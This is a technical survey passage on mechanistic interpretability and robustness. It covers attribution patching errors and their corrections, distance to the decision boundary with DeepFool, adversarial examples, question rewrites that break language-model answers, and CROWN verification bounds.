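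However, a logit difference requires choosing a wrong answer to compare with, and that choice can be arbitrary when several continuations are plausible. Kramár and colleagues mention this drawback and used log probability. The choice between the two metrics may not affect the size of the error much. For last-layer neurons in the language model Pythia-410M, *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports an average error of 38.9% with the logit difference and 40.9% with log probability, and the confidence intervals overlap widely.

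Gradient-based estimates fail completely when the metric is KL divergence from the original output. This divergence is zero before the patch and can't be negative, so the unpatched run is a minimum and every gradient there is zero. Syed, Rager and Conmy avoided the metric for this reason in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023).

### How close the estimates are

On GPT-2 small, Nanda found the estimates were good for head outputs and most layer outputs, but bad for the whole residual stream and the first feed-forward block. Both make up a large part of the state at their layer, so replacing either is a large change, and normalization responds to it nonlinearly.

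Syed and colleagues estimated the importance of edges, the connections from one component's output to a later component's input. They compared these estimates with real patching in a small model that completes Python documentation strings. The fit was weak, with an R² of 0.27, and the best-fit line had a slope of 0.531, which they interpret as a twofold overestimate.

That interpretation is doubtful. A regression slope equals the correlation times the ratio of the two standard deviations, and an R² of 0.27 means a correlation of about 0.52. The ratio is therefore about 1.02, so the estimated and real effects vary by nearly the same amount, and the low slope mostly reflects scatter. But the individual outliers examined were real overestimates. Along the path from one activation to the other, the metric rose quickly and then levelled off, so extrapolating from its initial slope overestimated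 the total change.

The rankings were still useful. Syed and colleagues kept the edges with the highest scores and compared them with circuits that researchers had found by hand. On average over three tasks, their method did better than ACDC, an algorithm that tests edges by real patching, although one version of ACDC did better on one task. A ranking only has to separate important edges from the many that have almost no effect. On the indirect-object task, only six edges outside the known circuit scored above 0.25 or below −0.25. The hand-found circuits are imperfect, so this comparison can't show which method is more accurate.

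The reliability of these estimates can differ between similar models. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, patched the residual stream in two robot-control models. The estimates closely tracked the effects of actual patching in GR00T N1.7 but not in π0.5. For both models, the metric was an error in predicted movements instead of a logit difference, so the metric cannot by itself explain the contrast.

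### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

Kramár and colleagues focused on false negatives, which are important components whose estimated effects are small. False positives matter less because they can be found by actually patching the top candidates.

They traced many false negatives to saturated attention. An attention head compares a query vector at one position with key vectors at other positions, and a softmax turns the resulting scores into weights. If only one key changes, its weight is a sigmoid function of its score. Suppose the sigmoid's input is 5, which gives a weight of 0.993, and the patch lowers the input to −5. The slope at 5 is only 0.0066, so the first-order estimate is a drop of 0.066. The weight actually falls to 0.007, a drop about 15 times larger.

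Their method, AtP*, recomputes the softmax exactly and uses the gradient only from there on:

A = (new attention weights − old attention weights)·(gradient of the metric with respect to the weights)

Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes. In Pythia-12B, it removed many of the false negatives.

Others came from cancellation, which self-repair can cause. Suppose a neuron directly adds 2.0 to the metric and a later layer responds by subtracting 1.9, for a total effect of 0.1. If the gradient overestimates that response by 5%, the estimated total is 0.005, one-twentieth of the true value. AtP* therefore repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute estimates. When the responsible layer is blocked, the estimate is 2.0. In a 12-layer model where no other layer matters, the average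 is about 0.19, large enough to keep the neuron on the list.

Averaging over many prompts makes this second fix less necessary, because cancellation tends to depend on the exact prompt. For neurons, Kramár and colleagues recommend ordinary attribution patching when averaging this way. They judged the methods by how quickly each one found the largest effects, and did not test whether the estimated sizes were right.

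### Do the errors start locally or downstream?

Zhang and Wang tested different sizes and concluded that most of the error comes from how the downstream network responds, not from a nonlinearity at the component itself. They argue that this makes local fixes such as AtP* incomplete.

The two papers largely measure different things, so both explanations can be right for the components they cover. Kramár and colleagues treat queries, keys, values and head outputs as separate components. Queries and keys feed straight into a softmax, the nonlinearity that Kramár and colleagues recompute. Zhang and Wang patch a head at its output, after the softmax. The next operation is a matrix multiplication, which is linear, so any error has to come from further downstream, including the softmaxes of later heads.

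Patching a neuron just before or just after its activation function has the same real effect, as Kramár and colleagues note, but the estimated effects differ. In Zhang and Wang's own results for Pythia-410M, the median error was 35.2% before the activation function and 4.3% after it. Most of the error before the activation function must therefore come from the function itself.

Zhang and Wang's main evidence against local causes is that a neuron's local curvature f″(z) hardly correlates with the curvature of the metric (r = 0.04), and that correcting with ½f″(z)δ² gives errors above 750%. But the chain rule gives

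d²m/dz² = f″(z)·m′(f(z)) + f′(z)²·m″(f(z))

The local term is f″(z) times m′, the metric's sensitivity to the neuron's output. Both tests leave out m′, which varies greatly from neuron to neuron, so they can't show that the local term is small.

In a direct comparison on attention heads, Zhang and Wang's correction had an error of 1.0%, compared with 2.9% for AtP* and 4.4% for ordinary attribution patching. However, they had to write their own version of AtP*, and they describe its gradient-blocking step differently from the original paper. They also tested head outputs, where AtP*'s recomputed softmax has no error to correct, so the comparison gives little evidence about queries and keys.

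### A second-order correction

Zhang and Wang's correction adds the next term of the Taylor series. Let H be the Hessian of m with respect to the component's activation. Then

real effect = A + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder
|remainder| ≤ L‖δ‖³ / 6

where L limits how fast the Hessian changes along the path. The quantity δᵀHδ is the second derivative of m in the direction of the patch. Computing it doesn't require the whole Hessian: differentiating the number ∇m·δ once more gives the vector Hδ, and its dot product with δ gives δᵀHδ. This takes about three times as long as ordinary attribution patching.

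The reliability score compares the correction with the estimate:

score = |δᵀHδ| / (2|A|)

corrected estimate = A + ½ δᵀHδ

Suppose A is 0.5 and δᵀHδ is −0.6. The score is 0.6 / (2 × 0.5) = 0.6, and the corrected estimate is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. If δᵀHδ were +0.6, the score would be the same, but the corrected estimate would be 0.8. If the score exceeds 1 and A and δᵀHδ have opposite signs, the correction reverses the sign of the estimate. When A is close to zero, the score is unstable, and the size of the quadratic term is more informative.

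The correction can overshoot if the Hessian changes a lot along the path. For example, the metric m(t) = 1 − exp(−4t) rises and then levels off, and a patch from t = 0 to t = 1 changes it by 0.98. The first-order estimate is 4 and the quadratic term is −8, so the corrected estimate is −4, which is further off and has the wrong sign. The score of 2 indicates that the estimate may be unreliable.

The multi-step version divides the patch into K equal parts and takes a new gradient and Hessian at the start of each:

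corrected estimate = Σ_k [∇m(a_k)·δ/K + δᵀH(a_k)δ / (2K²)]

where a_k = a + kδ/K and k runs from 0 to K − 1. The bound on the remainder shrinks by a factor of K². With five steps, the estimate in the example is 0.86.

Plateaus also require several steps. On the tanh curve used earlier, adding the curvature at the starting point hardly helped, but five steps give −5.16, close to the real change of −6.00. The score of about 10 would flag this component, but a researcher who computes scores only for components with large estimates would not compute this one.

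### Results on language models

Zhang and Wang measured log probability in models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. They used the indirect-object task, a task in which the second of two years must be later than the first, and factual completions. Their main error measure is the average absolute error for the five heads with the largest real effects, divided by the range of real effects across heads.

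| Model and task | Attribution patching | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, indirect object | 14.8% | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| GPT-2 small, years | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, years | 19.5% | 7.8% | 6.5% |
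| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

Five steps worked well on the indirect-object task in three of the four models shown. In Pythia-410M, the error more than doubled with one step, as in the overshooting example, and was only slightly below the original error with five.

On factual completions, five correction steps removed less than a tenth of the original error in the models shown. The estimates were much more accurate for typical heads than for these top five. Across all heads in a general set of prompts, the median error was 4–7% before correction and about 1% or less afterwards. But researchers most want accurate estimates for the heads with the largest effects.

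In GPT-2 small, the correction improved the estimate for head 4.11, which detects repeated names. The head's real effect is 0.765, the seventh largest of 144. Attribution patching estimated it at 0.174 and ranked it 27th. The corrected estimate was 0.404, which ranked 12th and gave a score of (0.404 − 0.174) / 0.174 = 1.32. The overlap between the estimated and real top 20 heads rose from 95% to 100%.

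### What the reliability score catches

Zhang and Wang tested how well the score identifies estimates with more than 50% error, using 3,600 estimates from Pythia-410M. A threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of the estimates, including 89% of those with more than 50% error (the recall). Only 36% of the flagged estimates had errors that large (the precision).

These figures imply that about 16% of all estimates were bad, so a flag roughly doubles the chance of a large error. Only about 3% of unflagged estimates were bad, so the score is better for ruling out large errors than for detecting them. The threshold also needs checking on each new task, because a threshold of 0.3 flagged only 7% of a different set of estimates from the same model.

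Computing the score requires δᵀHδ, and anyone who has that number can apply the one-step correction with almost no extra computation. Zhang and Wang report that correcting only flagged components in GPT-2 small kept 97% of the improvement with 28% of the computation, but this seems to leave out the computation needed for the scores. The flag is more useful for deciding where to use several steps or a real patch.

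### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients is an older method that averages the gradient over the whole path and needs no second derivatives. For S evenly spaced points along the path, t_1 to t_S,

estimate = (1/S) Σ_s ∇m(a + t_s δ)·δ

As S grows, this approaches the real effect, because integrating a slope along a path gives the total change. Zhang and Wang compared using ten points with using five steps of their correction, which takes the same number of backward passes. The results were statistically tied on seven of nine tasks, and the correction did better on the other two, by 0.2 and 0.3 percentage points.

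The factual results are puzzling by comparison. On Pythia-410M, the error was 64.4% with five correction steps and 63.9% with ten-point integrated gradients, although both methods converge on the real effect as steps are added. The metric may change too abruptly for either method to capture at these step counts, or the gradients and the real patches may measure slightly different quantities. In the second case, more steps would not help.

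Zhang and Wang estimate that integrated gradients would take about 25 GPU-days per task on Llama-3.1-8B, and call it infeasible there. By their own count, however, five correction steps take just as many backward passes per head. They attribute the lower cost of their method to batching: one Hessian product covers all components at once. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, show that such a joint product mixes in interactions between components. For component i it gives

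δ_iᵀH_iiδ_i + Σ_{j≠i} δ_iᵀH_ijδ_j

and only the first term belongs to a patch of component i alone.

In the invented network that computes 2ab, the correction makes an exact estimate wrong. Flipping a from 1 to −1 while b stays at 1 changes the output by −4, which matches the first-order estimate. The joint product for flips in both a and b assigns 8 to a, and adding half of that gives a "corrected" estimate of −4 + 4 = 0. Zhang and Wang measured the errors on Llama against real patching, so those figures remain valid, but it is uncertain whether the method takes less compute than integrated gradients.

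### Correcting from a few real patches

Zhang, Zheng and Wang's method, from October 2026, patches some neurons and uses the errors it finds to correct the estimates for the rest. It relies on the finding that errors on one prompt are often in the same direction. For each layer, it divides the neurons into eight groups by estimated effect, patches a few from each group, and adds the median error to the estimate for every unpatched neuron. It uses its remaining patches on the neurons with the largest estimates.

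The correction uses the median error because a few errors are much larger than the rest. If five sampled errors are −0.01, −0.02, −0.02, −0.03 and −0.40, the median is −0.02 and the mean is −0.096, so correcting by the mean would overcorrect most neurons. The sample also has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues instead used the median error of the neurons with the largest estimates, accuracy got worse in eight of nine settings.

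With 256 real patches per layer, the method lowered the average error on Gemma-2-9B by 17–26% compared with using the same time to patch only the largest estimates. The reduction was 11–24% on Qwen3-14B and 14–18% on Qwen3-32B. The method also had a lower error on Gemma-2-9B than the second-order corrections and integrated gradients at the settings tested. Most of the improvement is in the many small effects, since both the method and its baseline found nearly all of the ten largest.

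A second version learns each head's typical error from earlier prompts and uses it to correct the head's average effect on new ones. On factual completions, where derivative-based corrections did poorly, this lowered the error of the averages by 75–79% in two Qwen models, though the two studies used different models and metrics, so their figures aren't directly comparable. On the indirect-object task, the learned correction made Qwen2.5-7B's averages 52% worse. Where it helps, it takes an estimated 500 to 2,700 prompts to save as much computation as its measurements use.

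### A working order

1. **Screen.** Run attribution patching with the logit difference on all head outputs and on neurons after their activation functions. For queries and keys, recompute the attention weights. For whole layers or residual streams, skip the estimate and patch directly if the prompts are short, because there are few of them and the estimates are poor.
2. **Flag.** Compute the reliability score for a shortlist several times longer than the list you need, since head 4.11 would have missed a top 20. Start with a threshold of 0.3 and check it against a few real patches. Include some components with small estimates, in case they sit on a plateau.
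3. **Correct.** Apply one step and five steps to the flagged components. If the two results differ substantially, patch the component for real. With thousands of neurons per layer, the median error from a representative sample is a cheaper correction.
4. **Confirm.** Patch the top candidates one at a time, then all together, because self-repair can make the joint effect differ from the sum. To look for missed components, Kramár and colleagues patch random subsets of the rest and compare the average effect of subsets that include a component with that of subsets that don't. This puts a statistical upper limit on the largest effect still missing.

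## Estimating the distance to the decision boundary

Attribution patching estimates how much a known change moves the logit difference m. The reverse problem is to find the smallest change that brings m to zero. The length of that change is the distance to the decision boundary, a common measure of how robust a decision is. The distance is exactly |m|/‖r‖ for the last hidden state, but a gradient gives only an estimate at earlier layers and in the input.

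### Margin divided by gradient length

Let h be a state where m is positive, and let g be the gradient of m at h. The shortest step d that brings the first-order approximation m(h) + g·d to zero runs straight against the gradient:

d = −m(h) g / ‖g‖²
first-order distance = m(h) / ‖g‖

With a margin of 2 and a gradient of length 0.5, the estimated distance is 2 / 0.5 = 4. If the limit applies to the largest change in any single entry instead of the total length of the change, the estimate is the margin divided by the sum of the absolute values of g's entries instead of by ‖g‖.

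The estimate can be too low or too high. If the curvature is at most K throughout the surrounding region, Taylor's theorem puts the true distance D between two limits:

D ≥ (√(‖g‖² + 2Km) − ‖g‖) / K
D ≤ (‖g‖ − √(‖g‖² − 2Km)) / K

The upper limit exists only if ‖g‖² is at least 2Km. Otherwise, the slope may level off before m reaches zero.

### DeepFool

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) turns this estimate into an algorithm for image classifiers. It moves the image by the first-order distance against the gradient, recomputes the margin and gradient at the new point, and repeats until the predicted class changes. In one variable, this is Newton's method for finding a root.

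For f(x) = x² + x − 1 at x = 2, the value and the slope are both 5, so the first estimate of the distance to the boundary is 1. At x = 1 the value is 1 and the slope is 3, so the next point is 0.67, and the one after that is 0.62. The boundary is at x = 0.618, so the true distance is 1.38. The first estimate was too low because the slope decreases toward the boundary. Here K is 2, and the limits above are 0.85 and 1.38.

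The points approach the boundary at 0.618 without crossing it. DeepFool therefore multiplies the total step by 1.02, which moves the final point just past the boundary.

In more than one dimension, the boundary point DeepFool finds may not be the nearest. In the two-dimensional RMSNorm example, m is 0.76 at the state (2, 1) and the gradient has length 0.45, which gives a first-order distance of 1.68. The step leads to (1.25, 2.5), exactly on the boundary, but the boundary point (0.8, 1.6) is only 1.34 away. The gradient of a normalized score is perpendicular to the state, so DeepFool steps in that direction, while the shortest path to the boundary also shortens the state. If θ is the angle between the state and the readout direction, the estimate is 1/sin θ times the true distance, a factor close to 1 when the two are nearly perpendicular.

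With more than two classes, DeepFool computes the first-order distance to each competing class and steps towards the closest. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues state that it is not guaranteed to find the smallest change. On a small network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photos in ten classes, its changes averaged 3.0% of the image's Euclidean norm, compared with 3.9% for an earlier optimization method. DeepFool took 0.22 seconds per image, while the earlier method took more than 7.

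*Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (Mickisch, Assion and colleagues, 2020) used DeepFool to track the average distance from images to the decision boundary during training. This distance jumped after the first pass through the data and then mostly fell, even while test accuracy was still improving. It was about the same for training images as for new ones, which makes overfitting an unlikely explanation for the fall. The size of any change that flips the network's answer is an upper bound on the distance, so these averages may be too high.

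### A plateau makes the boundary look far away

Trained networks often have flat stretches around their hidden states, and there the first-order distance can be far too large. Consider

f(x) = 4σ(6(x − 1)) − 2

At x = 0, f is −1.99 and its slope is 0.059, so the estimated distance is about 34. The true distance is 1. DeepFool doesn't correct the error because the answer has changed at x = 34, so it stops after one step. The curvature of f is at most 13.9, which guarantees a distance of at least 0.53 but gives no upper limit on the distance.

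A binary search between the start and the end of the step would find the crossing at x = 1. But if a line crosses the boundary several times, a binary search may not find the first crossing. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) gives an algorithm that finds every linear piece of a ReLU network along a line, and therefore every crossing. In a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions, the algorithm found a stretch of "strong left" that evenly spaced samples had missed inside a "weak left" region.

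The plateau in this example comes from using probabilities. If the logit difference is m = 6(x − 1), then f is twice the difference between the two answers' probabilities. The first-order distance computed from m itself is 6/6 = 1, which is exact. In general, using the probability difference multiplies the first-order distance by

sinh(|m|) / |m|

This factor is about 34 at a margin of 6 and about 1,100 at a margin of 10. Mickisch and colleagues describe linearizing class probabilities, which could inflate their distances. But this error grows as a model becomes more confident, so it can't explain why the distances fell during training. Using logits instead of probabilities doesn't remove plateaus that arise in the layers before the readout.

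### Many small changes that add up

An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberate change that makes a model misclassify it, although a person would still classify it correctly. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that linear behaviour in many dimensions is enough to cause these errors, which had earlier been attributed to extreme nonlinearity.

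Suppose a linear classifier's score is w·x, and an attacker may change each of the n input values by at most ε. The best attack moves every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, which changes the score by

ε(|w_1| + … + |w_n|) = εan

where a is the average absolute weight. The change in each value stays the same as n grows, but the total grows in proportion to n.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. Suppose every weight has size 0.01 and each value changes by ε, which is 8/255 of the brightness range. If each change has the same sign as its weight, the weighted changes add up to 0.96. If the signs are random, most of the changes cancel, and the typical total is 0.017, about 55 times smaller. This is why random noise of the same size rarely changes the answer.

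For a neural network, Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the weights with the gradient of the training loss J:

change = ε sign(∇J)

The fast gradient sign method is exact for linear classifiers. With ε = 0.25, it raised the error rate of a linear classifier for handwritten 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99%. A nonlinear network trained on all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the images attacked this way.

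DeepFool later found much smaller changes, averaging 0.19% of the image's length on the image classifier GoogLeNet, compared with 4.7% for fast gradient sign. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the researchers ran fast gradient sign with one ε for all images, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them. Fast gradient sign also limits the change in each pixel instead of the total length of the change.

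Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), in *Adversarial Examples*, review two objections by Tanay and Griffin to the linear explanation. One is that the ordinary score w·x also grows with n, so the attack's relative effect need not grow. Whether it does depends on how well ordinary images align with the weights. If their signs are unrelated, w·x grows only with the square root of n, and the attack's relative effect does grow.

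The other objection is that some linear classifiers resist such attacks, so linearity in many dimensions can't be enough to make a classifier vulnerable. Tanay and Griffin instead blame a boundary tilted towards the data, so that a short step can cross it in a direction where ordinary images hardly vary. The LDA probe described earlier also puts a large weight on directions with little variation. Serban and colleagues conclude that linearity is not a full explanation, but that attacks based on it work very well.

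Sotoudeh and Thakur tested the linear explanation. If it were literally true, an image and its adversarial version would lie in the same linear region. They found many linear regions between the two, and usually more in the attack direction than in a random one. The gradient at the image also differed from the gradients at points between them by more than 250% on average.

These results rule out the literal version but are weaker evidence against an approximate one. The 250% figure compares whole gradient vectors, including components perpendicular to the attack, which don't affect the change along it. A better test would compare the predicted and actual change in the logit difference.

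Recent explanations of adversarial examples focus on superposition, the overlap between feature directions when a network stores more features than it has neurons. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) argues that superposition is at least one cause, and possibly the main one, because an attacker can change one feature by slightly changing many unrelated features that overlap with it. Small aligned effects again add up, but across features instead of pixels. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) also attributes attacks to this overlap, but notes that researchers don't yet know whether networks suppress the interference or use it.

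*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) proposes that the set of images a network confidently assigns to a class has too many dimensions. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, they estimated that this set has about 3,060 dimensions out of 3,072, compared with roughly 10 to 20 for natural images of one class. A set that fills nearly the whole space is close to every image. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets were more robust.

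The sampling method may explain part of that correlation. Salvatore and colleagues started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network's confidence was high. A less robust network reaches high confidence after a smaller change, so its samples stay closer to the noise, which varies in every dimension. The cause of adversarial examples is still disputed. Even the most robust of the 18 networks fell far short of human perception.

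### Curved boundaries

At a boundary point, let g be the gradient of m, H its Hessian, and v a direction of length 1 along the boundary. Apart from the choice of sign, the boundary's curvature in that direction is

κ = vᵀHv / ‖g‖

At a distance t along v, the boundary is about ½κt² from its tangent plane. For κ = 0.1 and t = 2, this gap is about 0.2.

The first-order distance can be inaccurate when the boundary is flat, as the RMSNorm example showed, and exact when the boundary is curved. For example, the function m(x) = ‖x‖ − 1 has a spherical boundary, but its slope is 1 along every line from the centre. At a point 3 from the centre, the first-order distance is therefore 2, which is the true distance. The estimate's accuracy depends on how m changes between the point and the boundary, while κ describes only the shape of the boundary.

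*Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) reported that decision boundaries near natural images have almost no curvature in the large majority of directions, and clear curvature, more often negative than positive, in the rest. However, *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017) showed that a flat model of the boundary can't fully explain why a single fixed change fools a network on many images. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) found that changes along the strongly curved directions shifted the class scores, while changes along the flat ones had almost no effect over a wide range of sizes.

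In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) report new measurements on CIFAR-10 networks and a formula that they say corrects errors in earlier curvature estimates. For each of 100 test images, they searched for the nearest boundary point, then the nearest in a perpendicular direction, and so on for up to 50 directions. The distance grew slowly and smoothly, so these images were close to the boundary across large subspaces, not just in a few directions.

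They then measured curvature for 50 images. The boundary was more curved near adversarial examples than between two ordinary test images, and more curved along the directions found by the attack than along random ones. Networks with ordinary training tended to have negative curvature near the images, which in their convention means the boundary bends away from the image. This agrees with the 2017 finding.

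### Training for local linearity

The training method affected the boundary's distance and curvature more than the architecture or test accuracy did. Paiton and colleagues found that adversarial training, which includes attacked images in the training data, moved the boundary further away and made it flatter. Mickisch and colleagues found that adversarial training largely prevented the distance from shrinking. Sotoudeh and Thakur counted up to five times fewer linear pieces in networks trained for robustness, over the same change in input. They leave open whether fewer pieces make a network robust, robustness reduces the number of pieces, or something else causes both.

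Training can also penalize nonlinearity, for example by searching a neighbourhood of x for the largest gap between J(x + d) and its first-order prediction, then adding the largest gap found to the loss. This should make first-order distances more accurate inside the neighbourhood, but it doesn't guarantee accuracy outside it or at points the search didn't check.

### Why a classifier can look more robust than it is

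A gradient-based attack can fail because the boundary is far away or because the gradient gives no useful direction. Multiplying a classifier's final weights and biases by 100 raises a margin of 10 to 1,000 without moving the boundary. The gradient of the training loss is then proportional to σ(−1000), about 10⁻⁴³⁴, which rounds to zero in standard floating-point arithmetic. The fast gradient sign method therefore leaves the input unchanged, and the classifier looks robust. The first-order distance is unaffected, because the margin and the gradient of the logit difference both grow by a factor of 100.

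An attack can also fail even when it has a direction. On some datasets, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found no ε large enough for fast gradient sign to fool a network on every image. They warn that imprecise attacks can lead to wrong conclusions about robustness.

Success against the attack used in training is weak evidence of robustness. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on fast gradient sign examples and lowered the error rate on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%, but the test used the same one-step attack. According to Mickisch and colleagues, stronger attacks broke most defences soon after the defences were published, and adversarial training tends to overfit to specific attacks.

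Salvatore and colleagues use AutoAttack, a set of several strong attacks, but point out that the measured accuracy is only an upper bound, because a better attack might succeed where these failed. A useful check is to attack the logit difference as well as the loss, from several slightly different starting points. If the result changes, one can use a line search to look for an earlier crossing.

### Predicting which rewrites break an answer

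Language models provide a test that uses natural changes to the input instead of optimized ones. In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (October 2026), Hu, Wang and colleagues examined why some rewrites of a question turn a correct answer into a wrong one. They applied six published kinds of rewrite, such as adding a red herring or restructuring a sentence, to 500 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark. Qwen3-32B answered 399 of the original questions correctly. It gave wrong answers to 193 (8.1%) of the 2,394 rewrites of those questions.

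The first-order test used the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, halfway through the model's 64 layers. Let δ be the change in that state caused by the rewrite. For each wrong option j, let m_j be the logit of the correct option minus the logit of option j on the original question, and let g_j be the gradient of m_j with respect to the hidden state. The score is

R = largest value over j of (−g_j·δ / m_j)

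If m_j is 4 and the predicted change is −1, then R is 0.25 for that option, so the rewrite is predicted to reduce the margin by a quarter. The linearized margin reaches zero at R = 1, and above that the linear approximation predicts a wrong answer.

Only one rewrite crossed that threshold. The rate was 0.25% (one of 399) for its kind and zero for the other five kinds, although 193 rewrites failed. R also ranked the rewrites poorly, with an AUC of 0.683, compared with 0.869 for the original question's smallest margin alone. The length of δ alone scored 0.462, slightly worse than guessing. Hu and colleagues averaged these figures over the six kinds of rewrite, each time testing on questions and a kind of rewrite that they had not used for fitting.

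R does worse than the margin alone, probably because dividing by a small margin magnifies errors in the gradient's prediction. If the gradient wrongly predicts that a rewrite helps the correct answer, a small margin makes R strongly negative, so a fragile question looks especially safe.

Later layers were more informative. A score that combined the original margin, the length of the change at layer 52 and its growth by layer 54 reached 0.953. However, this score uses hidden states that the model computes after reading the rewrite, shortly before it answers, so it measures part of the process that R has to predict.

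Hu and colleagues conclude that this approximation, which uses one token position and one middle layer, is inadequate. They state that they are not concluding that gradients are uninformative in general. As in the interpolation test, changing one hidden state leaves out whatever the rewrite changed at other positions, so the middle-layer result doesn't show how much of the failure comes from these missing positions and how much from curvature.

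A second experiment separated the two at layer 54, using 601 rewrites of questions from the reading-comprehension benchmark ReClor. The measure was the margin over the strongest wrong option on the original question:

| Quantity | Average size (logits) |
|---|---|
| Change caused by the full rewrite | 1.15 |
| Change from copying only the last token's state | 0.90 |
| Error of the gradient in predicting that copy's effect | 0.18 |
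| Error after averaging gradients along the path | 0.13 |
| Difference between the copy and the full rewrite | 0.39 |

At this layer, leaving out the rest of the prompt caused more than twice as much error as the gradient did. The gradient's estimate also improved prediction here, raising the AUROC from 0.974 to 1.000 when added to the margin and the two measures of change. However, only 14 of the 601 rewrites failed. The method also needs the original question and the correct answer, so it can't serve as a detector for new prompts. Hu and colleagues caution that success at a late layer does not validate the earlier test at the middle layer.

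The rewrites are another limitation. In an AI-assisted audit of 100 questions, three of the six kinds of rewrite failed a strict check for preserving the task, so some answers counted as failures may be reasonable answers to changed questions. The late-layer score did about as well on the rewrites that passed as on those that failed, but Hu and colleagues do not report this comparison for R.

### Guaranteed bounds

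To guarantee that an answer can't change within a neighbourhood, a method has to cover every point in it. CROWN, introduced in 2018, does this by bounding the logit difference m above and below with two linear functions that hold over the whole neighbourhood. A first-order approximation doesn't provide such bounds, because it matches m at one point and may lie above or below it elsewhere.

The only difficulty is at the nonlinear units. Suppose a ReLU unit's input z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) describes the two lines that CROWN uses:

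αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

The slope α can be any number from 0 to 1. A unit that can't switch within the neighbourhood is already linear there, so it needs no relaxation.

The earlier one-unit network, m(h) = 2 − h + 3·ReLU(h − 1), shows how the bounds work. Its first-order distance at h = 0 is 2, but m never falls below 1, so there is no boundary to reach. For h between −3 and 3, the unit's input h − 1 lies between −4 and 2. The unit has a positive weight, so the lower bound on m uses the lower line:

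m ≥ 2 − h + 3α(h − 1)

With α = 0, the bound falls to −1 at h = 3 and guarantees nothing. With α = 1/3, the terms in h cancel and the bound is 1 everywhere. The upper line, (h + 3)/3, gives

m ≤ 2 − h + (h + 3) = 5

The true values of m run from 1 to 5, so both bounds are exact. A later version, α-CROWN, searches for the best slopes automatically.

If a unit's weight is negative, the lower bound on m uses the upper line instead, as *BaB-ND* (2024) explains. In a deeper network, CROWN starts at the output and replaces each ReLU with the appropriate line, one layer at a time, until the bound depends only on the input. This works because linear combinations of linear bounds are still linear, as *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) points out. The result has the form m(x) ≥ A·x + b. If each input value may differ from x₀ by at most ε, the smallest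 value of the bound is

A·x₀ + b − ε(|A_1| + … + |A_n|)

If this number is positive, no allowed change can flip the answer. The largest ε for which the number is positive is a guaranteed lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary, where distance means the largest change in any one value.

Simpler interval methods compute a range for each unit separately. In the example, they would add the smallest value of 2 − h (−1) to the smallest ReLU output (0), although no single h gives both. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on a current version of the software, explains that CROWN's bounds are much tighter because it tracks such dependencies. The tutorial also gives bounds for other functions, including products of two varying quantities, which occur in attention. *Certified but Private* (2026) uses CROWN with ReLU and tanh networks and adds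 cryptographic proofs of the guarantees.

The bounds loosen with depth because each layer's relaxation depends on the ranges computed for the layers before it. The upper line is furthest above the ReLU at z = 0, where the gap is

−lu / (u − l)

A unit whose true input range is 0.2 to 1 is always on and needs no relaxation. But if looseness in earlier layers widens the computed range to −0.3 to 1.5, CROWN has to treat the unit as one that might switch, and the gap is 0.25. This widens the ranges in the next layer, so more units seem able to switch and the existing gaps grow. The weights can magnify these errors, and the worst cases CROWN assumes for different units may be impossible to reach together.

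β-CROWN reduces the looseness by splitting a unit into two cases, on and off, each of which is linear. Splitting every uncertain unit would remove the looseness in a ReLU network, but the number of cases can double with each split. Even without splitting, CROWN is hard to scale to large networks, according to *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2021), which proposes stopping the backward substitution after a fixed number of layers.

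The answer may be stable even when a method fails to certify it. If CROWN guarantees the answer up to ε = 0.01 and an attack first succeeds at 0.05, the true distance is between these values. A guarantee for a small neighbourhood of one hidden state also would not apply to a rewrite like those in Hu and colleagues' study, which can change the number of tokens and many hidden states at once.

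## Predicting what a push on the hidden state or the weights will do

Steering adds a chosen vector v to a hidden state while the network runs, multiplied by a strength α. If the logit difference m is locally linear around the state h, one gradient predicts the result at every strength:

m(h + αv) ≈ m(h) + α ∇m(h)·v

A plot of m against α should then be a straight line with slope ∇m(h)·v. If the same vector is added at several token positions, the slope is the sum of the slopes at those positions. Steering can therefore test the linear description as well as control a model. The same reasoning applies to small changes in the weights.

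### Measuring a dose-response curve

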